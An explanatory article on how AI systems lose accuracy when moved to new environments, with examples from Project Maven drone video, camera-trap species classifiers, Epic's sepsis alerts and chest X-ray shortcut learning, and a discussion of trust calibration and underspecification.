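# Trust in AI Systems Deployed to New Environments, and What Narrow Field Testing Misses

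## What changes when an AI system is used somewhere new?

Organisations usually test an AI system in a limited set of conditions and then use it in others, such as a second city for a driverless car or a second hospital for a diagnostic model. The inputs there differ from the data on which developers built and tested the system, so its accuracy can fall even if the software hasn't changed. Machine-learning researchers study this problem, which they call distribution shift. Human-factors psychologists have spent longer on a related question, whether operators trust automated systems more or less than the systems' performance warrants.

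Project Maven is an early military example. The US Department of Defense set it up in April 2017 to find objects automatically in drone video, and planned to focus first on 38 classes of object. The team trained the model on thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East. In December 2017, intelligence analysts with US special operations forces began using the software on video from the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists*, it correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and around 80% a little over a week into the trial, after six refinements of the algorithm. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, explained that the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that had not appeared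 in some of the training videos.

Accounts differ on where this happened and how long it took. Government Executive placed the trial in the Middle East and the six refinements within about eight days. Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, said in 2018 that the first deployment went to US Africa Command and that the team trained the algorithm six times in five days, according to Defense Daily. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who published a history of Maven that year, said the algorithms went to a base in Somalia. Africa seems more likely, since Floyd helped run the project and Manson's later reporting agrees with him. If so, the terrain below the drone was even less like the terrain in the training video than the first report suggested.

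### How a model depends on its training data

The Maven software was a machine-learning model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A training program runs the model on labelled examples and adjusts the parameters until its outputs match the labels, so nobody on the team wrote rules for recognising a car. Allen (2017), writing in the month of the deployment, reported that people had labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets, and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January. The project needed so many because the model had to work across different altitudes, viewing angles, image resolutions and densities of objects.

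A model built this way can only reflect regularities in its examples, and some of those are accidents of where the images were taken. If most vehicles in the archive stand on bare ground, bare ground helps predict a vehicle there, and the model may learn to rely on it. Engineers cannot easily detect this by inspecting the model. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the problem the model is meant to solve.

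Developers instead set some of the labelled examples aside, keep them out of training, and score the model on them at the end. A good score is evidence that the model works on further examples of the same kind, but only weak evidence that it works on other kinds. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) say that developers usually make a "closed-world assumption" that the training data, the test data and the data in service all come from one distribution. Two terms from the Department of Defense guidebook help to show where this assumption fails. Coverage means having enough examples, with enough variety, of every case the model should handle. Representativeness means that features and labels occur in the data with the same frequencies and correlations as in the place of intended use. An archive of Middle Eastern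 video could have had good coverage of trucks and still have been unrepresentative of trucks in African scrub.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Write x for an input, such as a frame of video, and y for the right answer, such as "truck". The data in any one setting then have a joint distribution, which factors into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x)

A distribution shift is any difference in P(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and right answers, between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. The difference can be in P(x), how often each kind of input turns up, in P(y | x), what the right answer is for a given input, or in both. An input unlike those in the training data is called out-of-distribution, and a shift that builds up over time in a system already in service is called drift.

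In a covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. When snow covers the ground, for instance, the frames look different, but a truck in them is still a truck. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then deployed at night.

An AI system's overall accuracy can fall in a new place even if its accuracy under each condition stays the same, because the mix of conditions changes. Suppose a detector is right on 95% of frames without snow and 50% of frames with snow. If snow appears in 2% of the test frames, its test score is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 94%. In a place where snow appears in 80% of frames, the score falls to 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 50%, or 59%. The detector was just as weak on snow during the test, but snowy frames were too rare to lower the score much.

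Most of what Shanahan described fits under this heading. Scrub and unfamiliar animals change how the frames look. Having fewer buildings changes the mix of objects, which some authors class separately as label shift. But if the picture alone is enough to identify the object, the correct label for each picture stays the same.

Concept shift is the reverse case, in which P(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different right answer. Suppose a model labels vehicles as friendly or hostile, and only the government's army drives a certain type of armoured car. Then rebels capture several dozen of them. The cars look the same, but the old label is now often wrong, and adding more pictures with the old labels does not help. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a civilian example, sorting news articles into local and world news, where the right category for the same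 article may depend on where the newspaper is. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) describes concept shift as perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what this type of model estimates.

Textbook definitions of covariate shift and concept shift hold one factor fixed while the other changes, but in a real move both can change. Hodge and colleagues list a car designed for US roads and imported to Britain among their causes of covariate shift, because the weather, other vehicles and road layout differ. Arguably, the move also involves concept shift, because the car must drive in the opposite lane even when it sees the same empty two-lane road.

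### The conditions behind a performance figure

Engineers of driverless cars call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain, or ODD. It includes place, weather, light, speed and type of road. A developer might specify motorways in dry weather by day, below a certain speed. Hodge and colleagues point out that safety claims are conditional on this domain, and that nobody can assume that the guarantees hold outside it.

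A model can also fail inside its ODD, because the ODD describes what the developer intends and the model only approximates it. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's ODD, and the developer has made no claim about it. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the ODD, yet the model may never have learned it. The model can also get signs wrong that the training data cover well enough, because of how its developers set up the training.

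A percentage is incomplete without the domain in which it was measured. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that the domain is "part of the claim itself" and not a qualification to add afterwards. They make the same argument about exposure. A system that covers more miles or meets harder conditions has more opportunities to fail, so a count of failures means little unless we know how many opportunities there were.

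Maven's reported 60% is hard to interpret. Government Executive gave no accuracy for the archived video, so the size of the drop to 60% is unknown. It is also unclear what the percentage measured. It could be precision (the share of the software's detections that were right) or recall (the share of real objects that it found). C4ISRNET reported Floyd's description of a sliding control that let operators see only detections with at least 80% confidence, or lower the threshold to 20% to see things they might otherwise miss. A lower threshold generally finds more real objects but raises more false alarms, so the same model can produce quite different percentages on the same video.

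This may partly explain why later accounts are much less flattering. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. That could be consistent with 80% if the two figures measured different things or came from different weeks. The officials who spoke to reporters in 2017 may also have been optimistic. Manson told The Wire China that the team struggled to work out how to test accuracy at all, partly because it had no baseline for human analysts. The 60% and 80% are best taken as rough figures from the people running the project.

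Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it applies only to one site, one type of drone and a few days in December, after several rounds of tuning to that site. C4ISRNET quoted Floyd acknowledging that an algorithm tailored for one area of the world "won't be perfect for another area", and Manson's reporting of far lower accuracy in later theatres supports this.

### Failures, failure modes and corner cases

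Floyd also mentioned that an algorithm might mistake a palm tree for a person. Each such mistake on a single frame is a failure. The tendency to label tall, thin plants as people is a failure mode, a distinct way the system goes wrong. A single failure mode can produce thousands of failures in an afternoon over a plantation and none over open desert.

A corner case is a rare situation that a system handles badly, often a combination of conditions that are each common. A detector may work on crouching people and in the long shadows of early morning, but fail to detect a person crouching in a long shadow. The rare traffic sign in the example from Hodge and colleagues is a simpler corner case, because the object itself is uncommon.

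When analysts using Maven saw a mistake, they could press a button labelled "train AI", which sent the surrounding frames to be relabelled and used for retraining. This is a sensible way to fix mistakes that occur at the site. But if the site has no snow or thick green forest, analysts can't report the failures that occur only in those conditions. Accuracy can therefore rise from 60% to 80%, as Maven's did, without fixing the failures that will matter at the next site.

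### Trust, reliance and reliability

Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly in given conditions, while trust is a state of the person who uses it. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which the field still draws on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person actually does with the system.

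Trust influences whether people rely on an AI system but does not determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated aid and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. An analyst may also follow software they distrust because they have too much video to check by hand. Researchers do not always distinguish trust from reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that studies of well-adjusted trust and studies of appropriate reliance largely use the same measurements, such as the number of times a user goes along with the AI's predictions. Such counts measure reliance, and trust has to be inferred from them.

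Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. Overtrust can lead to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

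A person's average level of trust is not enough to show whether that trust is well calibrated. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) ties calibration to a system's actual capability under the conditions users encounter, and to whether users recognise situations of high and low reliability and adapt to them. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An analyst with poor resolution might trust a detector almost as much at 40% accuracy as at 80%. That analyst could be well calibrated at a first site, where accuracy is 80%, and badly overtrust the detector at a second, where it is 40%.

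Reports also conflict on how Maven's first users reacted to what they saw. Allen wrote in December 2017 that military intelligence users had strongly praised it. Manson told Hendrix that the software assessed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and that it also picked up everything in view. The analysts found this distracting and quickly stopped using it. Kraus, drawing on the book, writes that the operators disconnected it. This low reliance might be called disuse, but it was probably a fair response if most detections were wrong.

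Reliance recovered after the project sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them. It also helped that, in one live operation, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted. Manson describes this as a breakthrough that began to win over even sceptical members of the project, but says the technology remained poor for years afterwards. One memorable success is weak evidence of reliability, and it can easily lead people to trust a system more than its performance justifies. Manson reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Maven's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, argued that putting AI on the battlefield before it was reliable was the only way to improve it and build users' trust.

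Moving an AI system can therefore change its performance without its users noticing. Whether they notice depends a good deal on the kind of error. An analyst watching the video can see when the software wrongly draws a box around a palm tree. If the software fails to mark a person, nothing on the screen shows the error, and the analyst will find it only by searching the same footage unaided, which is the work the software was supposed to save. Concept shift is even harder to spot, because the captured armoured car looks the same as before and the software labels it with the same confidence.

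## How far does performance fall in new terrain, seasons and sites?

Measuring a fall in performance requires scoring the same system in the same way in both the old and new environments. The public figures for Maven's first deployment do not allow this comparison, but wildlife biologists have better data. They leave camera traps, which are triggered by heat or motion, at fixed points for months, and experts later label the pictures. Each camera's background therefore barely changes, and no photographer chooses the shots. Researchers can exclude some cameras' pictures from training and use them to test how a model performs at a new site.

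### Wildlife cameras at new sites

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier to name the species in a picture, using images from ten of the cameras. They then tested it on pictures those ten cameras took on other days, and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training. Both tests had the same species in similar proportions. The main difference was the scene around the animal, so this is close to a pure covariate shift.

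The classifier got 19% of images wrong at the familiar cameras and 41% at the new ones. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, which removes most of the background, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. The error rate at the new cameras was still more than twice the rate at the familiar ones.

More pictures from the same ten cameras would not have helped much. In a supplementary experiment, accuracy on cropped images from new cameras rose only from 80.6% to 83.4% when the researchers trained on all the images from each camera instead of a quarter of them. They also estimated that a model needs about 500 training images of a species to reach a certain error rate at familiar cameras, and about 10,000 to reach the same rate at new ones. That 20-fold difference is rough, because the lines they fitted to the data explained only about a quarter of the variation.

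Detecting animals transferred to new cameras better than identifying them. On single frames, the detection score, which combines precision and recall, was about 77% at familiar cameras and 71% at new ones. The cameras take bursts of up to five frames, and when the researchers judged each burst by its most confident detection, the two scores were almost equal at about 85%.

In other studies, the drop in performance at new sites varies widely. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites work on pictures from Parks Canada in which the best of six models scored 95.6% at its training locations and 68.7% at unseen ones. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) reports that a model trained on US pictures scored 81.8% on Canadian pictures of the same species. The same paper gives a more encouraging result from Gabon. Whytock and colleagues, who had designed their study around new sites from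 the start, tested a model on 23,868 images from 227 camera stations that had supplied no training data. It got 90% right, even though some of the species were new to it.

Moves between continents produce much larger falls, but these reflect new animals as well as new scenery. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) tested CLIP, a general model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text, after adding a small trainable component called an adapter. With the adapter trained on Serengeti pictures, the model scored 84.8% on further pictures from the Serengeti and 16.2% on the new-site pictures from Beery and colleagues' American cameras, where a model trained on African species had to name bobcats and coyotes. An earlier competition, described in *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019), also changed both animals and scenery, and its organisers concluded that the methods of the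 time could not handle the combination.

Before adaptation, CLIP scored 34.7% on the same American pictures, so training it for the Serengeti cut its accuracy in America by more than half.

### The same camera in a later month

Even when a camera stays in place, its site changes as leaves fall, snow arrives and animals migrate. Beery and colleagues found that splitting their pictures by a single date made the test harder, because vegetation and species had changed with the season, so they alternated training and test days instead. Their 19% error at familiar cameras was therefore measured on pictures taken in the same weeks as the training pictures, and would probably be higher in the following season.

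Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, studied this kind of drift at 546 cameras, each with at least six months of pictures. They divided each camera's pictures into periods of about 30 days, trained a model on everything up to the end of one period, and tested it on the next. They started with BioCLIP 2, which was trained on biological images and text and can name more than 800,000 species.

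For 20 of the cameras, Jeon and colleagues compare BioCLIP 2 as released with copies retrained on each camera's past pictures. The released model averaged 75.8% accuracy, while the retrained copies averaged 53.2% on the following period. At one camera, accuracy fell from 66% to 11%. More careful retraining on the past pictures raised the average to 82.2%, above that of the released model.

The change of season only partly explains the 53%. Many species had appeared rarely or not at all in the earlier months, and the score weights rare and common species equally. But Jeon and colleagues also found large changes in backgrounds and in the mix of species from one period to the next. Good accuracy at a site in past months did not guarantee it in the months that followed.

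### Snow and a new sensor angle

Military figures are scarcer and come with much less detail about the tests. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's algorithms. In snow, Maven's figure dropped to 30%. These are still the standard figures, and *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (March 2026), from the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, cites the 60% and the 30%.

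These figures don't include a human score for snow. Snow can hide a vehicle from people too, so if the soldiers' accuracy also fell a long way, part of Maven's drop would reflect harder pictures rather than a weakness of the model. Maven's 60% in good weather is also well below the human score, so snow accounts for only part of its shortfall.

Such software can still be useful when its accuracy is low. An Air & Space Forces Magazine article on a targeting exercise mentions another Army test, in which AI alone reached 44% precision and human analysts reached about 85%. Analysts who used the AI to decide where to look exceeded 95%. The AI narrowed the search, and people threw out its mistakes. This arrangement probably works less well in snow, because an algorithm that misses most snow-covered tanks cannot direct analysts to them.

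The weakness in snow goes back at least to 2022. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that Maven's algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks in the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion. The US team collected more satellite images, pressed Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms, and had the algorithms retrained overnight on the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv.

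The algorithms then began to find possible targets, and Kraus writes that by May 2022 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing their locations to the Ukrainians, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. These counts don't show how many of the software's detections were right. If Bloomberg's figures describe the retrained algorithms, which seems likely given the date, then accuracy in snow was still half its level in good weather after two years of work.

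Public evidence since then is limited. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. But a strike can go wrong for many reasons other than a recognition error, so this is only indirect evidence about the software.

Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition on board drones has not been successful. The Pentagon took Maven algorithms that had looked for objects such as tanks in satellite images and supplied them with large amounts of data on Chinese ships so that they could run on a drone. They could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson attributes the disappointing results partly to late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting software to many types of drone, so distribution shift is at most one of the causes. Some people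 have argued to Manson that in a war at sea it may be enough for an algorithm to detect a ship, even if it can't tell which ship it is. This argument fits Beery and colleagues' finding that detection of animals transfers better than identification, but it assumes that every ship in the area is hostile.

A US Air Force test had a more extreme result than Maven's in snow. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor looking at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25% of the time, while its stated confidence was about 90%.

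The program had done well under the original conditions, but the article gives no figure, so the size of the drop in performance is unknown. The test also changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so nobody can attribute the result to the angle alone.

Simpson found the program's confidence more worrying than its accuracy. A model usually computes a confidence score for each answer, and when those scores are sound, answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. In this case, confidence and accuracy were 65 points apart. A confidence filter like Maven's could have let most of the program's wrong answers through. Beery and colleagues also found individual errors made with high confidence at new cameras. Their classifier labelled a bobcat as a cat in all three frames of one burst, with an average confidence of 82%.

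### Drones in Ukraine

Some AI systems have done far better in difficult conditions than the methods they replaced. In *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the Washington think tank CSIS reports on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It estimates that 10–20% of drone strikes succeed under manual control and 70–80% with autonomous navigation. Autonomous navigation therefore often lets Ukrainian forces use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

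The gain comes largely from how Russian jamming affects each method. A human pilot needs skill and a working radio link, while a drone that steers itself over the last stretch can continue if it loses the link. CSIS compares the two methods within the same war, so the result does not show that the software would do as well in a different place.

The figures are also approximate. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, which fits a rise from 20% to 70% or 80% but not a rise from 10%. The figures appear to come from interviews, including some with people who make drones or drone software. The strikes were not very precise, since Ukrainian forces expected them to land within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point of the target.

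According to CSIS, fog, rain, snow and darkness can significantly reduce the effectiveness of the optical and infrared sensors that target recognition depends on. Radar and acoustic sensors can fill in, but they also have limits. Target recognition works at up to 2 km in the best conditions and at about 1 km on average in combat. The 70–80% success rate is an overall estimate, and the rate in fog or snow is presumably lower.

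CSIS also describes a drone that performed poorly in a new environment for reasons that had little to do with its AI model. The American company Skydio designed its X2 to US military requirements from the early 2010s, with places like Iraq and Afghanistan in mind, where jamming was rare or absent. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, and in Ukraine it lost communications and range. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement. They also had to improve the drone's visual navigation, which had worked only below 30 metres because the ground offers too few visual features from higher up. They extended it to 300 metres.

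These gains all come from aerial systems. Ground robots have to deal with mud, ditches and rubble, and CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to use autonomous navigation in them. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines by remote control.

### Sepsis alerts in different hospitals

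Hospitals publish scores for the same software from many sites, which armies rarely do. In 2018 Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

Researchers usually evaluate such models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known outside test, at a large academic hospital, where the model's AUC was 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts in 18% of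 all hospital stays.

Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the model's first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of that spread may come from differences in how researchers defined sepsis and counted predictions. Even so, a hospital that relied on another's result could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how well the model would work for its own patients.

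Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, using scores the software produced during real care. The first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the second 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own tests of the second version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results were close to Epic's or better. But all four health systems had first tuned the new version on their own past patients, so the study doesn't show how well it would have transferred without local tuning.

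Even with local tuning, hospitals needed different alarm thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. The model rates each patient from 0 to 100. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the alarm at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

The precision of the alerts depends on how common sepsis is as well as on the model. Let s be the sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases that the model flags), c the specificity (the share of other patients that it leaves alone) and p the share of patients with sepsis. Then:

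precision = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

At Oregon Health & Science University, sensitivity was 60%, specificity was 88% and sepsis prevalence was 6.4%, which gives a precision of about 26%. If prevalence there were 1.8%, as at MetroHealth in Cleveland, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, precision would fall to about 8%. About one alert in twelve would be correct instead of one in four, even though the model would be just as good at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. MetroHealth's actual precision was 20%, because specificity was higher there. Precision at Michigan was 13%.

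The 60% sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour for patients who had no blood count yet, then excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If those patients count as missed, the model flagged about 42% of all cases there, fewer than a hospital would expect from the 60% figure. An alert might have added little for people who arrived already septic, however.

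More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to Epic.

### Have larger and more broadly trained models narrowed the gap?

Many of the largest drops in performance on wildlife camera pictures come from older models. Beery and colleagues used Inception-v3, a network first trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Developers now often start with a foundation model, trained on a much larger and more varied collection, and adapt it to their task. Santamaria and colleagues trained several such models on Beery and colleagues' pictures and tested them at known and new cameras, which allows a comparison across eight years.

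| Model | Accuracy at known cameras | Accuracy at new cameras | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, cropped images (Beery and colleagues) | 91.9% | 80.4% | 11 |
| CLIP with a simple classifier (Santamaria and colleagues) | 78.1% | 67.2% | 11 |
| BioCLIP with an adapter (Santamaria and colleagues) | 77.1% | 63.5% | 14 |
| WildIng (Santamaria and colleagues) | 84.1% | 75.8% | 8 |
| WildCLIP (Santamaria and colleagues) | 91.7% | 84.5% | 7 |

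WildCLIP, a version of CLIP for wildlife pictures, did no better than the 2018 model at known cameras but made about a fifth fewer errors at new ones. Broad training alone was not enough for this improvement. CLIP with a simple classifier on top was less accurate than the 2018 model at both known and new cameras, and the gap between the two was the same as the older model's. BioCLIP, trained on about ten million images of living things, had a wider gap. WildCLIP's training, unlike that of the other two, also adjusts the part of CLIP that processes images.

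The comparison is inexact because Beery and colleagues cropped their pictures with hand-drawn boxes, while Santamaria and colleagues used an automatic detector. The test by Santamaria and colleagues therefore leaves out animals that the detector missed, which are probably also harder to identify.

Averages also hide large differences between sites. Jeon and colleagues ran BioCLIP 2, the successor to BioCLIP, at all 546 of their cameras without local training, and gave it a list of the species that live at each one. Accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162. The problem of moving to a new site is close to solved for the first group, but people using the model at the second group would need to check its answers.

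Fergus ran a similar test in Britain on about 20,000 hand-checked pictures. It included two broad models, DeepFaune from a French consortium and SpeciesNet, which Google trained on more than 65 million images. It also included an earlier version of DeepFaune that Fergus had tuned on British species. Against a British species list, the tuned model scored 88.8%, compared with 56.5% for DeepFaune and 59.0% for SpeciesNet.

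For DeepFaune, a broad model, this apparently severe failure in a new country comes mainly from the labels. DeepFaune reports any squirrel as "squirrel", while the test had separate labels for red and grey. When Fergus scored both models on DeepFaune's coarser categories, DeepFaune got 91.4% and the tuned model 88.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. DeepFaune coped well with British woods and gardens, but British conservationists need to tell the two squirrels apart because the law protects red ones and treats grey ones as an invasive species.

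Fergus then applied the same tuning, with no new British data, to the newer model that the latest DeepFaune is built on. Accuracy on the British list rose from 88.8% to 90.6%, and the difference on the coarser categories shrank to 0.8 points. In this case, a better starting model did improve results at new sites. Tuning on a tenth of the British training pictures, about 150 per species, worked about as well as tuning on all of them.

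Evidence of this kind is harder to find outside wildlife research. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that better methods of learning from medical data have not alone made models transfer reliably between institutions, and that foundation models add uncertainty about how well their general training fits a particular clinic. The second version of Epic's model improved a great deal, but it is a conventional prediction model with local tuning, so its success is not evidence that broad training helps.

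Jeon and colleagues say that predicting which sites a foundation model will do well at before deployment is an open problem. For now, the reliable way to find out is to label some pictures from the new site and test the model on them.

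## Why can a system that passed its tests fail elsewhere?

A model can learn to rely on features that predict the label only at the sites that supplied its training data. Testing the model on more data from those sites will not reveal this, because the features still predict the label there.

### Shortcuts

Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented one in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on images from NIH and Mount Sinai to detect pneumonia, and kept all the Indiana images for testing.

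The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two training hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. The higher figure was misleading even for the training hospitals, because the AUC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone.

The pooled score was higher because pneumonia appeared in 34% of images from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from NIH. In the pooled data, 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from NIH. The AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, so a model that scores every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient ranks most pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

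The network could easily have learned this rule. When the researchers trained another network to name the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 image regions were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

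Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia model would use a patient's hospital to predict the disease. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
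|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an image's hospital of origin predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on its own test, but it did no better in Indiana. It is less certain whether the shortcut made the network worse in Indiana, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia and the margins of error are wide. In the original experiment, the network trained on both hospitals did at least as well in Indiana as networks trained on either one alone. The harm in that experiment was that the network's test score of 0.931 would have led a new hospital to overestimate how well it would perform there.

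A model trained and used at a single hospital can still have this problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The emergency department's machines came from a different manufacturer, and the hospital's archive stored their images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

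A model that relies on a shortcut can even pass a test at a new hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many archived X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube, and a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It would then do well on archived X-rays from almost any hospital. But a patient who has just arrived in an emergency department has no tube yet, so the model could miss the collapsed lung.

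### Models that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two models trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, which shortcuts alone don't explain. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

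Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. The standard model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate only this difference from early case counts. If infections grow at a rate of 0.25 a day, β = 0.5 with D = 4 days and β = 0.35 with D = 10 days fit the early counts equally well. But the first pair gives a forecast of about 15% of the population infected at the peak, and the second gives about 36%.

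A neural network's many parameters leave much more room for ties like this. Training starts from random parameter values set by a number called the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images showed no clear relation to its score on the pixelated ones.

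More training data raised the average score but did not stop scores from varying between copies. The researchers also made 30 copies of a larger model that had first learned from a much bigger collection of images. These copies averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, and their scores still varied about nine times as much as on ordinary images.

The seed mattered much less for ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The ResNet-50 copies averaged 26% accuracy there with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so they all did about equally badly.

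Simple models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from their genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so the models could use different variants and still do about equally well on British people. On people from other backgrounds, accuracy varied far more from model to model. The models' performance rankings in the two groups had a correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

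A developer who picks the copy with the best test score may therefore do little better in the new environment than one who picks at random. To tell the copies apart, the developer needs a test on which they perform differently.

### Test data from the same sites, days and sensors

Developers often pick their test examples at random from all their data. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that this can leave the same artefact in both the training and the test data, so a model that relies on it still does well on the test. Near-duplicates make the problem worse. A camera trap takes several frames of one animal, and a hospital may take several X-rays of one patient. A random split puts some of these images in the training data and others in the test data, so the model can score well partly by recognising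 the individual.

Keeping related examples on the same side of the train-test split prevents this. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a review of how to evaluate diagnostic AI, recommends splitting data by patient and by time, so that the test patients come later than the training patients.

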